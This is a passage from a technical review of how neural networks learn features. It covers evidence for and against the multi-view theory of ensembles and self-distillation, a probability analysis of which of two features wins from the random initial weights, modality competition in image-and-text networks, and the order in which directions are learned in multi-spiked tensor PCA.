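Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether ensembles help only by averaging out random variation between networks. They drew synthetic data from normal distributions or mixtures of them, and used small networks to label it, without building in pairs of sufficient features. Accuracy varied more between seeds than on CIFAR, typically by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, yet ensembles gave almost no benefit, whether or not some labels were wrong. Random variation alone is therefore not enough for an ensemble to help.

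The theory fits less well after distillation. It predicts that a distilled student has nearly all the features, so an ensemble of such students should add little. Ten distilled ResNet-34s averaged 73.57% accuracy individually and reached 75.60% as an ensemble, a gain of about two points compared with the original five. Students also fell short of their teachers. The ResNet-34 student obtained about 40% of the ensemble's gain, and the wider student about 72%.

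Ensembles give more direct evidence for several sufficient features in the experiment that trained new networks on only some channels of an intermediate layer. With an eighth of the channels, the narrower networks averaged 69.2%, but an ensemble of eight, each with a different eighth, reached 78.2%, close to the 79.6% of an ensemble with all the channels. Allen-Zhu and Li also averaged the channels in groups of eight and gave every network the same averaged input. Single networks still averaged about the same, 68.9%, but their ensemble reached only 72.9%. Different groups of channels therefore contain different useful information, and each group is enough for most images. The experiment doesn't show that the random seed decides which information a network uses when it receives all the channels. For that, Allen-Zhu and Li offer only heat maps of a few car images, in which ten ResNet-34s with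 different seeds rely on different parts of the car.

### Objections and rival explanations

Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) make the most direct challenge in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, first pointing out that the earlier baselines were weak. Their single ResNet-18 reached 76.30% accuracy on CIFAR-100, almost as much as Allen-Zhu and Li's ensemble of ten ResNet-34s. Self-distillation still raised that accuracy to 77.73%, so stronger training didn't remove the effect. Allen-Zhu and Li's wider networks also started from a strong baseline and gained three points from ensembling.

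Pham and colleagues then repeated self-distillation, using each student as the next teacher. If every student added its own features to those of its teacher, accuracy should rise each time. They tried twelve settings on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose in the first round in eleven settings, but kept rising for three rounds in only two. In a typical case, accuracy went from 95.57% to 95.80%, then 95.58% and 95.62%.

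The theory predicts small later gains. With two equally strong features per class, each round halves the remaining error from missing features, so a first gain of 0.23 points should be followed by gains of about 0.12 and 0.06. Differences of this size are hard to detect with three runs per setting. Allen-Zhu and Li had also found only very small gains from repeated rounds. However, small predicted gains don't explain why accuracy fell in the second round in all six settings without extra data augmentation (random alterations of the training images).

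One possible reason is that these students matched their teachers from the start of training. In Theorem 4, the student first learns its own features from the true labels and only then copies its teacher. A student that copies from the start might learn the teacher's features at the expense of its own. Pham and colleagues did find that the outputs of students and teachers became more alike with each round. However, Allen-Zhu and Li found almost no difference in accuracy between the two procedures after a single round, which counts against this explanation.

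Pham and colleagues also distilled ensembles of two to nine networks. Larger ensembles produced better students, as the theory predicts, but the ensemble always beat its student. They regard this gap as contradicting the multi-view account. It does contradict complete transfer, the idealised result in Theorem 3, but a student that learns only some of the missing features would produce the same pattern. They also found that an ensemble of independently trained networks beat an average of a network and its successive students. This fits the account well, since one would expect it if only independent seeds provide independent features.

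Their own explanation is that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. On CIFAR, the first student was in a flatter region than its teacher, and later students were not consistently flatter still. This matches the accuracy results better than the multi-view account does. The match was poorer on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, because the first student was more accurate than its teacher but in a slightly less flat region by both measures. Learning extra features could also go along with flatter minima, so both explanations could be true.

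Other work explains self-distillation without any new features. *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) shows theoretically that it can act as an average over the labels of similar examples, which helps most when some labels are wrong. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) trained only the final layer of a ResNet on cat and dog images with noisy labels, so the network's features were fixed. Self-distillation still improved performance by about 5% in some conditions, and much of the benefit remained when the teacher supplied its predicted class instead of probabilities. This mechanism may contribute little to Allen-Zhu and Li's results, since CIFAR has few wrong labels. But an improvement from self-distillation is weak evidence that the original network was missing features unless the experiment also measures the features.

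The evidence from ensembles is stronger, and newer experiments extend it. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tested image networks on data unlike their training data by fitting a linear classifier to their internal outputs. Combining networks with different seeds worked much better than using one larger network, even though it had more parameters. Training the networks to represent images differently from each other improved the result substantially, which suggests that networks that differ only in their random seeds miss some useful features. In language models, Yunis found no version of this method that beat ordinary ensembles with random seeds.

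*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes distillation from ensembles of language models with 300 million parameters each. Students trained on text generated by the individual models did better than students trained on text from the averaged ensemble. So distillation from separate models can work well for language, but we can't tell from this result whether those models had learned different features.

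*Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) finds that image networks are more accurate when their predictions rest on more separate pieces of evidence, each sufficient by itself. It identifies these pieces separately for each image and model, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's features are patterns shared by a whole class.

Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, tested the data model. They trained 20 ResNet-18s on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and took the 50 main directions of variation in each network's last hidden layer as its features. They grouped features that were highly correlated across networks, which gave 680 groups, and recorded which images contained each one.

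In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, images that show more of their class's features are easier, because any network will have learned at least one of them. Jiang and colleagues found instead that their networks were more confident on images with fewer features, and that images with many features tended to be unusual examples or objects seen from rare angles. They propose a model in which typical images contain a few common features and unusual images contain many rare ones.

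The two studies measure different things, which weakens the contradiction. A direction in the last hidden layer may combine wheels and headlights into a general "car" signal, and a typical car would then count as having one feature where Allen-Zhu and Li would count two. An unusual image might weakly activate many directions, including some that belong to other classes. Even so, the result is evidence against dividing real images into a large majority with every feature and a small minority with only one.

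Jiang and colleagues also found that the more images contained a feature, the more of the 20 networks had learned it. Common features appeared in most networks, and the researchers suggest that rare features account for the differences between networks' predictions. Each network trained on its own random subset, so the differences can't be attributed to initial weights alone. Still, the pattern suggests that features in real images differ widely in strength, unlike the evenly matched pairs in Theorem 4. If so, the benefit of a new seed depends on how often a weaker feature wins.

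## How likely is the weaker feature to win?

The weaker feature wins if its largest initial alignment is more than kappa times the stronger feature's. The initial weights come from a bell curve, so we can calculate the chance of this without training the network. The initialization scale cancels, so the chance depends only on kappa and the width m. The calculation assumes a growth order q of at least 3 and orthogonal features, whose initial alignments are independent.

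### One neuron

Suppose that a single neuron could learn either feature and starts with a positive alignment with both. Plot its alignments as a point, with the stronger feature on the horizontal axis and the weaker one on the vertical axis. Two independent draws from the same bell curve favour no direction, so the point is equally likely to lie at any angle between 0 and 90 degrees. The weaker feature wins if the point lies within an angle of arctan(1/kappa) of the vertical axis. As a share of the right angle, this is

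P = (2/π) arctan(1/kappa)

The weaker feature has a 50% chance of winning when kappa = 1, 37% when kappa = 1.5, 30% when kappa = 2 and 6% when kappa = 10. For large kappa, the chance falls only in proportion to 1/kappa.

A negative alignment doesn't grow, so if one alignment is negative and the other positive, the feature with the positive alignment wins. Among all starts with at least one positive alignment, the weaker feature therefore wins with probability (1 + P)/3. This is 35% even for kappa = 10, mostly because the neuron often starts with a negative alignment with the stronger feature. As neurons are added, it quickly becomes unlikely that all of them start this way. With ten neurons, it happens in only about one in 1,000 runs.

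### Many neurons

With m neurons, we compare the largest of m draws for one feature with the largest of m draws for the other. As m grows, the largest draw increases slowly and varies less between runs. In 90% of runs, it lies between 1.9 and 3.3 standard deviations of a single draw for m = 100, and between 3.4 and 4.4 for m = 10,000. The ratio of the two maxima is therefore usually closer to 1 in a wider network, and one feature is less likely to lead by a fixed factor kappa.

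A short argument shows how much rarer. The chance that one draw exceeds t standard deviations is roughly e^(−t²/2). Let T be the typical maximum of m draws, the level that about one draw in m exceeds, so that e^(−T²/2) is about 1/m. To beat a typical stronger feature, the weaker one needs a draw above kappa × T. A single draw achieves this with probability

e^(−kappa² T²/2) ≈ (1/m)^(kappa²)

There are m draws, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about m times this, or

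m^−(kappa² − 1)

This leaves out factors that grow only like powers of log m. One comes from the tail of the bell curve. According to a standard bound that *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) restates, the chance of exceeding t lies between (1/t − 1/t³) and 1/t times the height of the curve at t. The stronger feature's maximum also varies from run to run. Including both effects gives, for a fixed kappa above 1 and large m,

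P ≈ (Γ(kappa² + 1) / kappa) × (4π ln m)^((kappa² − 1)/2) × m^−(kappa² − 1)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The additional factors are large in practice. For kappa = 1.5 and m = 100, the bare power of m gives 0.3%, the fuller formula gives 6.8%, and numerical integration over the exact distributions gives 4.4%. For m = 10,000, the three values are 0.001%, 0.033% and 0.029%.

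The table shows the results of numerical integration. The row for one neuron assumes that both alignments are positive.

| Neurons | kappa = 1.2 | kappa = 1.5 | kappa = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 37% | 30% |
| 10 | 37% | 23% | 11% |
| 100 | 22% | 4.4% | 0.19% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 0.40% | 1 in 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.7% | 0.029% | 1 in 100 million |

If two features are equally strong, each has a 50% chance of winning at every network width. Otherwise, the stronger feature's chance of winning rises as the network widens, slowly if the strengths are close and very fast if they aren't. More neurons give both features the same number of extra draws of initial weights, but the weaker feature needs a lucky draw to win, while an ordinary one is enough for the stronger feature.

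In most runs where the weaker feature wins, its best initial alignment is unusually high and the stronger feature's is unusually low. For kappa = 1.5 and m = 100, these alignments are typically about 3.2 and 2.0 standard deviations, whereas the median for either feature is normally 2.5.

These probabilities also determine how useful additional seeds are. For kappa = 1.5 and 100 neurons, we would need to train about 23 networks on average to find one that learned the weaker feature of a given class. With 10,000 neurons, we would need about 3,400, so an ensemble of ten networks of that width would almost always miss this feature.

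The two features may also have different numbers of neurons available. *Anti-Concentration Inequalities for the Difference of Maxima of Gaussian Random Vectors* (2024) uses the fact that each of several interchangeable draws is equally likely to be the largest. So if two features are equally strong but one has three times as many neurons, the one with more neurons wins 75% of the time. A weaker feature needs far more neurons to compensate. At kappa = 1.5, it would need roughly 6,000 to have an even chance against a stronger feature with 100.

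### How feature size enters

Strength grows with the q-th power of a feature's size. If one feature is c times as large as the other and equally frequent, then

kappa = c^(q/(q−2))

This is c² for q = 4 and c³ for q = 3. If the features are equally large but one is f times as frequent as the other, kappa is f^(1/(q−2)). With q = 4, a feature reaches kappa = 1.5 if it is 22% larger than its competitor or 2.25 times as frequent. With q = 3, it needs to be only 14% larger or 1.5 times as frequent.

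A modest difference in size therefore makes the outcome almost certain. For q = 4 and 100 neurons, a feature 1.5 times as large as its competitor loses about once in 3,000 runs, and one three times as large loses less than once in 10^18 runs.

As q increases, kappa falls towards c, so chance matters more when the activation function is steeper. For a feature that is 20% larger, kappa is 1.73 with q = 3, 1.44 with q = 4 and 1.26 with q = 10.

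### Networks with two types of input

Huang and colleagues apply the same comparison of maxima to networks that receive both images and text. When engineers train all parts of such a network together, it is sometimes less accurate than the better of two networks trained on one input type each, even though it receives more information. Researchers call the input types modalities, and Huang and colleagues call their explanation for this lower accuracy modality competition.

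In their data model, each example has one of K labels and consists of two inputs, X1 and X2, one of each type. Each class has one feature in each input type, and the features within a type are orthogonal. Input r has the form

X_r = M_r z_r + noise

where the columns of the matrix M_r are the K features and z_r lists their sizes. Most of the sizes are zero. In a sufficient input, the feature of the correct class has a size between 1 and some constant. In a small share μ_r of cases, the input is insufficient: this feature is so faint that traces of other classes' features outweigh it. A product photograph may not reveal what the product is for, for example, although its title does.

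The network uses late fusion. In early fusion, as *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) defines the terms, a network processes the raw inputs jointly from the start, whereas in late fusion it first extracts features from each input separately and then combines them. For class j, Huang and colleagues' network computes

f_j(X) = the sum over l from 1 to m of σ(w_{j,l,1} · X1) + σ(w_{j,l,2} · X2)

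Each class has m neurons for images and another m for text, and the two groups interact only through the shared factor 1 − p.

Property 6.1 states that each class has a winning modality at the start of training, which is the input type whose score is higher by a factor of at least 1 + 1/polylog(K), where polylog(K) is some power of log K. The tensor power bound implies that the loser's alignment is still near its initial value when the winner's becomes large. The rest of the proof shows that the loser's alignment stays near that value until training ends.

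Theorem 5.2 says what this means for the trained network. It classifies every training example correctly. However, to see what each half has learned, Huang and colleagues test it alone, using only its own type of input. Let p_r be the chance that input type r wins, averaged over the classes. With probability p_2, the half that processes input type 1 has an error of at least 1/K on new examples, and the same holds with the numbers exchanged. The theorem adds that

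p_1 + p_2 = 1 − o(1), and each p_r is at least m^(−O(1))

As K grows, o(1) goes to zero and the exponent O(1) stays bounded. So one of the two input types almost always wins, but neither is certain to be the winner.

A corollary gives the error of the complete network as about p_1 μ_1 + p_2 μ_2. The network fails on an example if the input type that won for its class is insufficient. Suppose images are insufficient in 1% of cases and texts in 3%, and each wins half of the classes. The network trained on both then has an error of 2%, compared with 1% for a network trained only on images. A network that had learned both features of every class could use the text whenever the image was insufficient, so its error would be close to zero.

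The competition determines the weights in this average. It depends on how large an input type's features are when that input is sufficient, not on how often the input is insufficient. An input type with large but unreliable features can therefore win most classes and make the network perform worse than a network that ignored that input type.

### Why neither input type is certain to win

The two statements about p_1 and p_2 both rely on the largest of m draws being spread out. Exact or near-exact ties are rare because the maximum is not concentrated at any one value. Results of this kind are called anti-concentration bounds. *Comparison and anti-concentration bounds for maxima of Gaussian random vectors* (2013) proves that, for draws with standard deviation 1, the chance that the maximum lies within ε of any given number is at most

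4ε (a + 1)

where a is the average maximum. For 100 draws, a is about 2.5, so the bound is 14ε. The actual chance is at most about 2ε, but the bound has the advantage of holding for correlated draws too.

This applies to the competition if we hold one feature's maximum fixed. The two scores are then nearly tied only if the other maximum falls in a narrow window around a particular value. For a relative margin of ε, the window's width is proportional to ε times the size of the maximum, which grows like √(ln m). The factor a + 1 also grows like √(ln m), so the chance of a near-tie is at most of order ε ln m. This is the bound in Huang and colleagues' lemma, up to a small additional term. The bound goes to zero if the margin shrinks faster than 1/ln m. Near-ties are not negligible at ordinary widths and margins. With 1,000 neurons and equal strengths, the two scores are within 2% of each other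 in about 11% of classes.

The lower bound on p_r also uses the tail of the bell curve. The stronger input type's maximum is below its median half of the time. Independently, the weaker type's maximum exceeds kappa times that median with a probability of order m^−(kappa² − 1), up to logarithmic factors. The product of these two probabilities is a lower bound on the chance that the weaker type wins. For kappa = 1.5 and m = 100, the bound is 0.6%, well below the exact 4.4%, because it leaves out all the other ways the weaker type can win. Huang and colleagues' lemma has the same exponent, and they cite Allen-Zhu and Li for the method of proof. The unspecified power of m in the theorem on data with two sufficient features per class is therefore also essentially kappa² − 1.

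### What the theorem leaves open

With 100 neurons, if one input type's features are three times the size of the other's, the weaker type's chance of winning is below 1 in 10^18, as calculated above, which is too small to observe in any experiment. Huang and colleagues write that both types keep a non-trivial chance of winning even when one type's features are far larger, but this is true only asymptotically. The exponent stays bounded as K grows, but its value depends on the strength ratio and may be large.

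The theorem also assumes that m is only a power of log K. Then m^(−O(1)) is 1/polylog(K), which goes to zero more slowly than any power of 1/K, so the weaker input type still wins many of the K classes. If m were proportional to K, the expected number of classes the weaker type wins would be about K × K^−(kappa² − 1), which goes to zero once kappa exceeds √2 (about 1.41). We can therefore infer little from the theorem about networks with far more neurons per class than it allows.

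Each class has its own neurons, so its competition is independent of the others, and one seed can produce different winners for different classes. With 100 classes, kappa = 1.5 and 100 neurons per class and input type, the weaker type wins 4 or 5 classes on average, and it wins at least one in about 99% of runs. With 10,000 neurons instead of 100, it wins at least one in only about 3% of runs. If images are stronger for some classes and text for others, each type wins many classes at any width, but mostly those where it is stronger.

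Huang and colleagues describe an error of 1/K as almost random guessing, but a network that fails on only one of K classes has that error. Random guessing has an error of 1 − 1/K. With 100 classes, the two errors are 1% and 99%. The theorem's bound is therefore weak, although the argument behind it suggests a larger error. Because the competition happens class by class, the error should be close to the share of classes that the input type lost.

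Property 6.1 is stated with a failure probability smaller than any power of 1/K, but the supporting lemma only shows that each class has a clear winner with probability 1 − 1/polylog(K). With many classes, we should therefore expect some to have no clear winner. The analysis then covers most classes rather than all, though this barely changes the average error.

### An experiment with images and text

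Huang and colleagues tested their account on an internal dataset of products, each with a photograph and a title. They used about 600,000 products for training and 10,000 for validation. Two small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, processed the photographs and the titles separately. Each had six layers. The combined network added the transformers' outputs and passed the sum to a linear classifier.

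The better of the two single-input networks was more accurate than the combined network. Huang and colleagues then took each half of the combined network, froze its weights and trained a new linear classifier on its output. Both halves did worse than networks trained on the same input type alone, so joint training had made each half less useful.

The losses differed between classes. For "fabric" and "business", for instance, the image-only network had some success, but the frozen image half had zero accuracy. There were similar cases for text. We would expect this if each class had its own competition, and it would be harder to explain if one input type dominated the whole network.

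However, the experiment doesn't show that the winners were decided by chance. Huang and colleagues report no comparison between seeds, and text may have won "fabric" because titles name the material, in which case it would win from almost any initial weights. The networks also differ from those in the theorem. They are transformers with many layers, and the AdamW optimizer rescales each weight's update, so the growth law with a fixed q may not describe their early training.

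### When strength or the point of fusion decides

In linear networks, one input type can suppress another with almost no role for chance. One such network passes two inputs, a and b, through separate hidden layers and adds the outputs. Each half multiplies two layers of weights, and both layers grow, so its growth order is 2. From small weights, each half grows exponentially at a rate equal to the covariance between its input and the target.

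Suppose that the target is a + b, the loss is the squared error, a has standard deviation 2, b has standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. The initial growth rates are 4 + 2ρ for a and 1 + 2ρ for b, so the network learns a first. In doing so, it also uses a to predict whatever part of b it can. The growth rate for b then falls to 1 − ρ², because only the part of b that a can't predict remains useful. If both halves start equally small, the time needed to learn b, divided by the time needed to learn a, is

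1 + 3/(1 − ρ²)

This is 4 for uncorrelated inputs, 5 for a correlation of 0.5 and about 17 for 0.9. If training stops between the two learning times, the network relies on a alone. A different seed changes both times slightly, but in the limit of small initial weights, it doesn't change their order or ratio.

*Structured Latent Modeling for Supervised Multimodal Information Decomposition* (2026) cites recent analyses of such learning dynamics as evidence that correlation between the inputs is the fundamental cause of the bias towards one of them. This is compatible with the example, where correlation delays learning of the second input, but covariance with the target still decides which input the network learns first.

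The architecture also matters. In deep linear networks, the more layers the inputs pass through before they are combined, the longer the network relies on only one of them. If the network has more weights than the data can determine, this reliance can become permanent. Some nonlinear networks behave the same way. A designer can therefore change how long one input dominates by combining the inputs at an earlier or later layer, without changing the data or the seed.

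These results show that modality competition alone isn't enough to conclude that initial alignment caused it. They don't contradict Huang and colleagues, whose activation function has a growth order of at least 3.

### Recent tests of modality competition

There is good evidence that joint training can leave one input type poorly learned. *Detached and Interactive Multimodal Learning* (2024) summarises experiments in which the parts of a jointly trained network that process each input do worse than separately trained ones. This can happen even when the complete network is more accurate than any single-input network, so high overall accuracy can hide the problem.

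Most recent explanations emphasise the strength of the feature. In *SiMO* (2026), a study of object detection for vehicles, a network trained jointly on camera images and LiDAR (distance measurements from laser pulses) did worse than one trained on LiDAR alone. The researchers attribute this to LiDAR directly giving the positions of objects in space, which a network must infer from flat images. The LiDAR part learns faster and then suppresses the camera part. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) uses a similar explanation, the greedy learner hypothesis, which holds that networks favour whichever input reduces the loss fastest.

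If LiDAR's features are much stronger, Huang and colleagues' theory also predicts that LiDAR wins nearly every time in a wide network. The two accounts' predictions differ only when the input types are closely matched. *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) comes closest to such a case. It examined three networks that detect anomalies from colour images and depth measurements. To track how much each network learned from each input, it used a quantity based on the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a network's predictions are to its weights. The networks learned about as much from colour as from depth when trained on one input at a time, but when they received both, one input suppressed the other in all three networks.

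The growth law predicts such a large imbalance between well-matched inputs when q is at least 3. But similar learning curves don't guarantee equal strengths, and a small, consistent difference in strength could produce the same imbalance. If chance decides, which input is suppressed should sometimes change with the seed. The study also found that helping the suppressed input early in training, while preserving what the network learned from the dominant one, prevented the imbalance. This supports the idea that the early phase matters, whether chance or strength determines its outcome.

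*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) proposes a different cause. It argues that neurons in the part of the network that combines the inputs respond to features from several inputs at once, and that networks tend towards simple solutions that use few independent directions. Together, these tendencies entangle one input's features with noise from another, and the network loses the first input's features. This cannot happen in Huang and colleagues' model, where each neuron processes only one input type and the network adds the neurons' outputs. Practical networks usually have trainable layers after fusion, so both causes could operate in them.

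In *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025) extend Huang and colleagues' model by first training each half of the network alone. Joint training then starts with alignments that have already increased, rather than small random ones. Tang, Xu and colleagues track each input type's competitive strength, which, like the score, depends on its alignment and the strength of its signal.

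The effect depends on how long each half trains. Too little training leaves the original competition in place, and dividing the training badly between the halves can widen the stronger input's lead or make the weaker input win. If the two halves begin joint training with balanced competitive strengths, both can learn. Tang and colleagues prove that the test error is then at most of order 1/K², whereas it is at least of order 1/K when one input loses.

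Researchers using CREMA-D, a dataset of audio and video recordings, trained the audio half of a network alone for 5 epochs (passes through the data) and varied the training time for the video half. Increasing the video half's training from 1 epoch to 100 raised the final accuracy from 60.1% to 81.3%. Their full method, which adjusts the schedule automatically, improved accuracy by an average of 7.7% across four datasets.

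The state of the network when joint training starts clearly has a large effect here. But the experiment doesn't directly test random initial alignment, because a trained half differs from a random one far more than two seeds differ from each other. A hundred epochs of training also give the network a much better video half, which would help even without any competition. Earlier work that Tang and colleagues cite found that ordinary separate training followed by joint fine-tuning was no better than joint training from the start. One proposed reason is that some useful features exist only in the combination of both inputs, so neither half can learn them alone.

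## In what order are several features learned?

With two features, comparing their initial scores shows which one becomes large first. With more than two, learning one feature may change the conditions for the others, so the initial scores may not determine which are learned second or third. In one simplified problem, however, they determine the entire order.

### A model with several hidden directions

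The problem is multi-spiked tensor PCA (principal component analysis), which Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo (2024) study in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in High Dimensions for Multi-Spiked Tensor PCA*. It has r unknown directions v1, …, vr in N dimensions, all of length 1 and orthogonal to each other. Each observation is an array of numbers with p indices, or a tensor of order p:

Y = W + √N (λ1 v1^⊗p + … + λr vr^⊗p)

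Here W is random noise, v^⊗p is the array of all products of p coordinates of v, and λi is the size of the signal along vi, with the signals numbered from largest to smallest.

The algorithm keeps r estimates x1, …, xr, which play the part of neurons and start in random directions. At each step, it takes a new observation and moves the estimates slightly in the direction that most increases

λ1 ⟨Y, x1^⊗p⟩ + … + λr ⟨Y, xr^⊗p⟩

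where the brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add up". It then adjusts the estimates so that they again have length 1 and are orthogonal.

To follow this process, it is enough to track the alignment of every estimate with every direction, mij = vi · xj, which Ben Arous and colleagues call a correlation. There are r² of these. With N = 500 and r = 3, nine correlations summarise the behaviour of 1,500 adjustable numbers. Each correlation starts at around 1/√N in size, and while all of them are small, they grow independently:

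mij′ = p λi λj mij^(p−1)

in suitable units of time. This is the growth law with growth order p and strength p λi λj. The factor λj appears because the algorithm gives estimate xj the weight λj.

Ben Arous and colleagues treat the tensor problem as a benchmark for multi-index models, in which the label depends on the input only through its inner products with a few directions. These models are standard examples of functions that neural networks can learn much more efficiently than kernel methods in high dimensions. With one hidden direction, the difficulty of finding it from a random start depends on the information exponent, the order of the first non-zero term in the label function's series expansion. The tensor problem corresponds to a function with a single term of order p.

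The benchmark differs from the car classifier in two ways. Its estimates must stay orthogonal, so two of them can't settle on the same direction, whereas many neurons in the classifier can become wheel detectors. The signal for one direction also doesn't shrink when the algorithm finds another, so there is no gradient starvation. We can therefore use the benchmark to study the order of learning, but not to explain why a network would leave a sufficient feature unlearned.

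### Sequential elimination

For p of at least 3, a simple procedure gives the order. Form a table with one row per direction and one column per estimate, and enter

λi λj mij(0)^(p−2)

in row i and column j. This is the score of the pair raised to the power p − 2, apart from a constant. Find the largest entry, which identifies the first direction to be learned and the estimate that learns it. Delete that row and column, find the largest remaining entry, and repeat.

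Theorem 1.5 states that, for any signal sizes, the algorithm recovers exactly these pairs with a probability that tends to 1 as N grows. The theorem requires the number of observations to exceed N^(p−2) by more than a factor of log N. Another theorem shows that the pairs reach a correlation near 1 in the order in which they are selected.

Ben Arous and colleagues call this process sequential elimination. Suppose the largest entry is m11, the correlation between x1 and v1. It grows first, while the other correlations stay near their initial values. Once m11 reaches a size of order N^(−(p−2)/(2p)), the orthogonality constraint starts to push down the correlations in its row and column. For p = 3 and N = 1,000,000, this happens when m11 is about 0.1, a hundred times its initial value, and x1 is still far from v1. As x1 turns towards v1, its correlation with every other direction must fall because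 its length is fixed. The other estimates lose their correlation with v1 because they must stay orthogonal to x1.

The correlation m22 is in neither the deleted row nor the deleted column. It may also fall, but by at most about (log N)/N, which is far less than its initial size of 1/√N. It therefore keeps its place in the competition, and once the correlations around it are small, it grows by the same law as before, so the initial values still predict the second winner after the first has finished.

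The weaker direction can be learned first, as in an example with p = 3 and N = 10,000. Let λ1 = 2 and λ2 = 1, and suppose the four correlations start as follows.

| Direction | Estimate | Initial correlation | λi λj | Entry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | x1 | 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 | eliminated |
| v1 | x2 | 0.006 | 2 | 0.012 | learned second |
| v2 | x1 | 0.015 | 2 | 0.030 | learned first |
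| v2 | x2 | 0.011 | 1 | 0.011 | eliminated |

The largest entry pairs the weaker direction, v2, with x1. Deleting that entry's row and column leaves only the pair v1 and x2, even though the entry for v1 and x1 was larger. Ranking all four entries once would therefore give the wrong second pair.

In units where mij′ = λi λj mij², each correlation would become large at a time equal to one over its entry. The correlation between x1 and v2 therefore becomes large at about time 33. By then, the correlation between v1 and x2 has grown only from 0.006 to 0.010, and it becomes large at about time 83. With these signal sizes, the weaker direction is learned first in about 23% of starts in which all four correlations are positive.

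If p is even, a negative correlation grows towards −1 and the estimate recovers −vi. If p is odd, a negative correlation stays near zero, so the table has zeros in place of the negative correlations and may run out of positive entries before every direction has a partner. For p = 3 and two equal signals, a calculation from the selection rule gives a 35% chance of recovering both directions, 58% for only one and 6% for neither. A wide network mostly avoids this problem because it has many neurons per feature.

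### How strong must a direction be to come first?

Ben Arous and colleagues also prove a result about when each direction goes to the estimate with the same number, so that the strongest signal goes to x1, the next to x2, and so on. Suppose that all initial correlations are positive and that each signal is larger than the next by a factor of at least

(24/√(2π) × η √(ln η))^(p−2)

for some η above 1. Theorem 1.3 then states that each estimate recovers its own direction with a limiting probability of at least 1 − 1/η.

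For p = 3 and η = 10, a 90% guarantee requires one signal to be about 145 times as large as the next (9.57 × 10 × 1.52). With p = 4, the required ratio is about 21,000. Even a 50% guarantee at p = 3 requires a ratio of 16.

These numbers are far larger than necessary. For two directions, we can calculate the probability directly from the selection rule. The pairs almost always match in order if λ1 times the correlation m11 exceeds λ2 times the larger of m12 and m21, after allowing for the shared factor λ1. For independent draws from a bell curve, conditioned to be positive, this has probability

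(2/π) arcsin(R² / (1 + R²)), where R = λ1/λ2

This reaches 90% at a ratio of about 9 and about 99.4% at a ratio of 145. At p = 4, it reaches 90% at a ratio of about 80.

The proof is conservative because it requires the stronger signal to win even in the worst case, when its initial correlation is at the lower limit and its competitor's is at the upper limit. All initial correlations fall within these limits with high probability. This is clearest in Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo (2026), *Langevin Dynamics for High-Dimensional Optimization*, where the required signal ratio is three times the ratio of these limits, raised to the power p − 2, plus a small margin. That paper's main theorem has the same dependence on η but does not specify the constant, so the figure of 145 applies only to the 2024 statement.

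Even the direct calculation requires a large ratio R, because each direction has only a few estimates. The strongest direction is not learned first when its one relevant correlation starts near zero, and the chance of this falls only in proportion to 1/R. Such a start is much rarer in a network with many neurons per feature.

### Order 2: strength decides

For p = 2 the tensor is a matrix, and each correlation grows exponentially, as in the earlier case of growth order 2. If each signal is larger than the next by any constant factor above 1, even 1.1, every estimate recovers its own direction with probability tending to 1. The theorem doesn't require the initial correlations to be positive.

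Losing correlations grow more than they do for p = 3. Suppose that λ1 = 2λ2 and N = 10,000, so that all correlations start near 0.01. By the time m11 becomes large, m12 and m21 have grown about tenfold, to about N^(−1/4), or 0.1. They start to fall only when m11 reaches about √(λ2/λ1), or 0.71, so elimination happens late.

Ben Arous and colleagues simulated both cases with N = 500 and signals of sizes 3, 2 and 1. In the run with p = 3, the estimates recovered the directions in a permuted order, while in the run with p = 2, each estimate recovered its own direction. These single runs can't confirm the probabilities, but they illustrate how the same differences in signal size can have different effects.

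If all signals are equal and p = 2, the estimates recover the space that the directions span but not the individual directions. Any rotation within that space gives the same loss, so an estimate may end up as a mixture of v1 and v2. Sequential elimination does not occur. It is still unknown what happens when the ratio between the signals approaches 1 as N grows. The guarantee for separated signals requires a larger N when they are close, which agrees with the earlier calculation that networks with growth order 2 can learn similar features nearly together.

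### Does noise change the order?

The algorithm above uses each observation once, but practical training often reuses data. *Permutation Recovery of Spikes in Noisy High-Dimensional Tensor Estimation* (Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo, 2025) analyses that case with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. The selection rule still gives the order when p is at least 3, and the signals don't need to be separated.

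When data is reused, slightly more than N^(p−2) observations are still enough for the first direction, but the proof needs more than N^(p−1) for the rest. At the start, the estimates are independent of the noise, which keeps the noise's influence small. The proof can no longer use this independence after the algorithm has found one direction. Ben Arous and colleagues attribute the gap to their method of proof, and their simulation supports this. With p = 3, N = 1,000 and signals of sizes 3, 2 and 1, gradient flow found all three directions from 1,000 observations, while N^(p−1) is one million.

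In another run, with signals of sizes 2, 1 and 0.1, it found the first two directions but not the third, whose signal was lost in the noise. A feature can therefore go unlearned because it is too weak for the amount of data, even if no other feature takes away its training signal.

Langevin dynamics adds random motion to every step of gradient flow. Near the start, this motion is about as large as the correlations, so it might change their order before any of them becomes large. If it does, the initial weights alone won't predict which direction comes first. For p of at least 3, Ben Arous and colleagues therefore prove recovery only when the signals are well separated, and they leave open whether a sharper proof could remove this condition. For p = 2, the random motion has little effect on the order, and any constant separation is again enough.

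### Linear networks learn the strongest direction first

The case p = 2 has an older counterpart in linear networks. As Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues recount in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed in 2013 that these networks learn the relationship between inputs and outputs one part at a time. Saxe and colleagues started from initial weights already aligned with the task, but later work found the same behaviour from small random weights.

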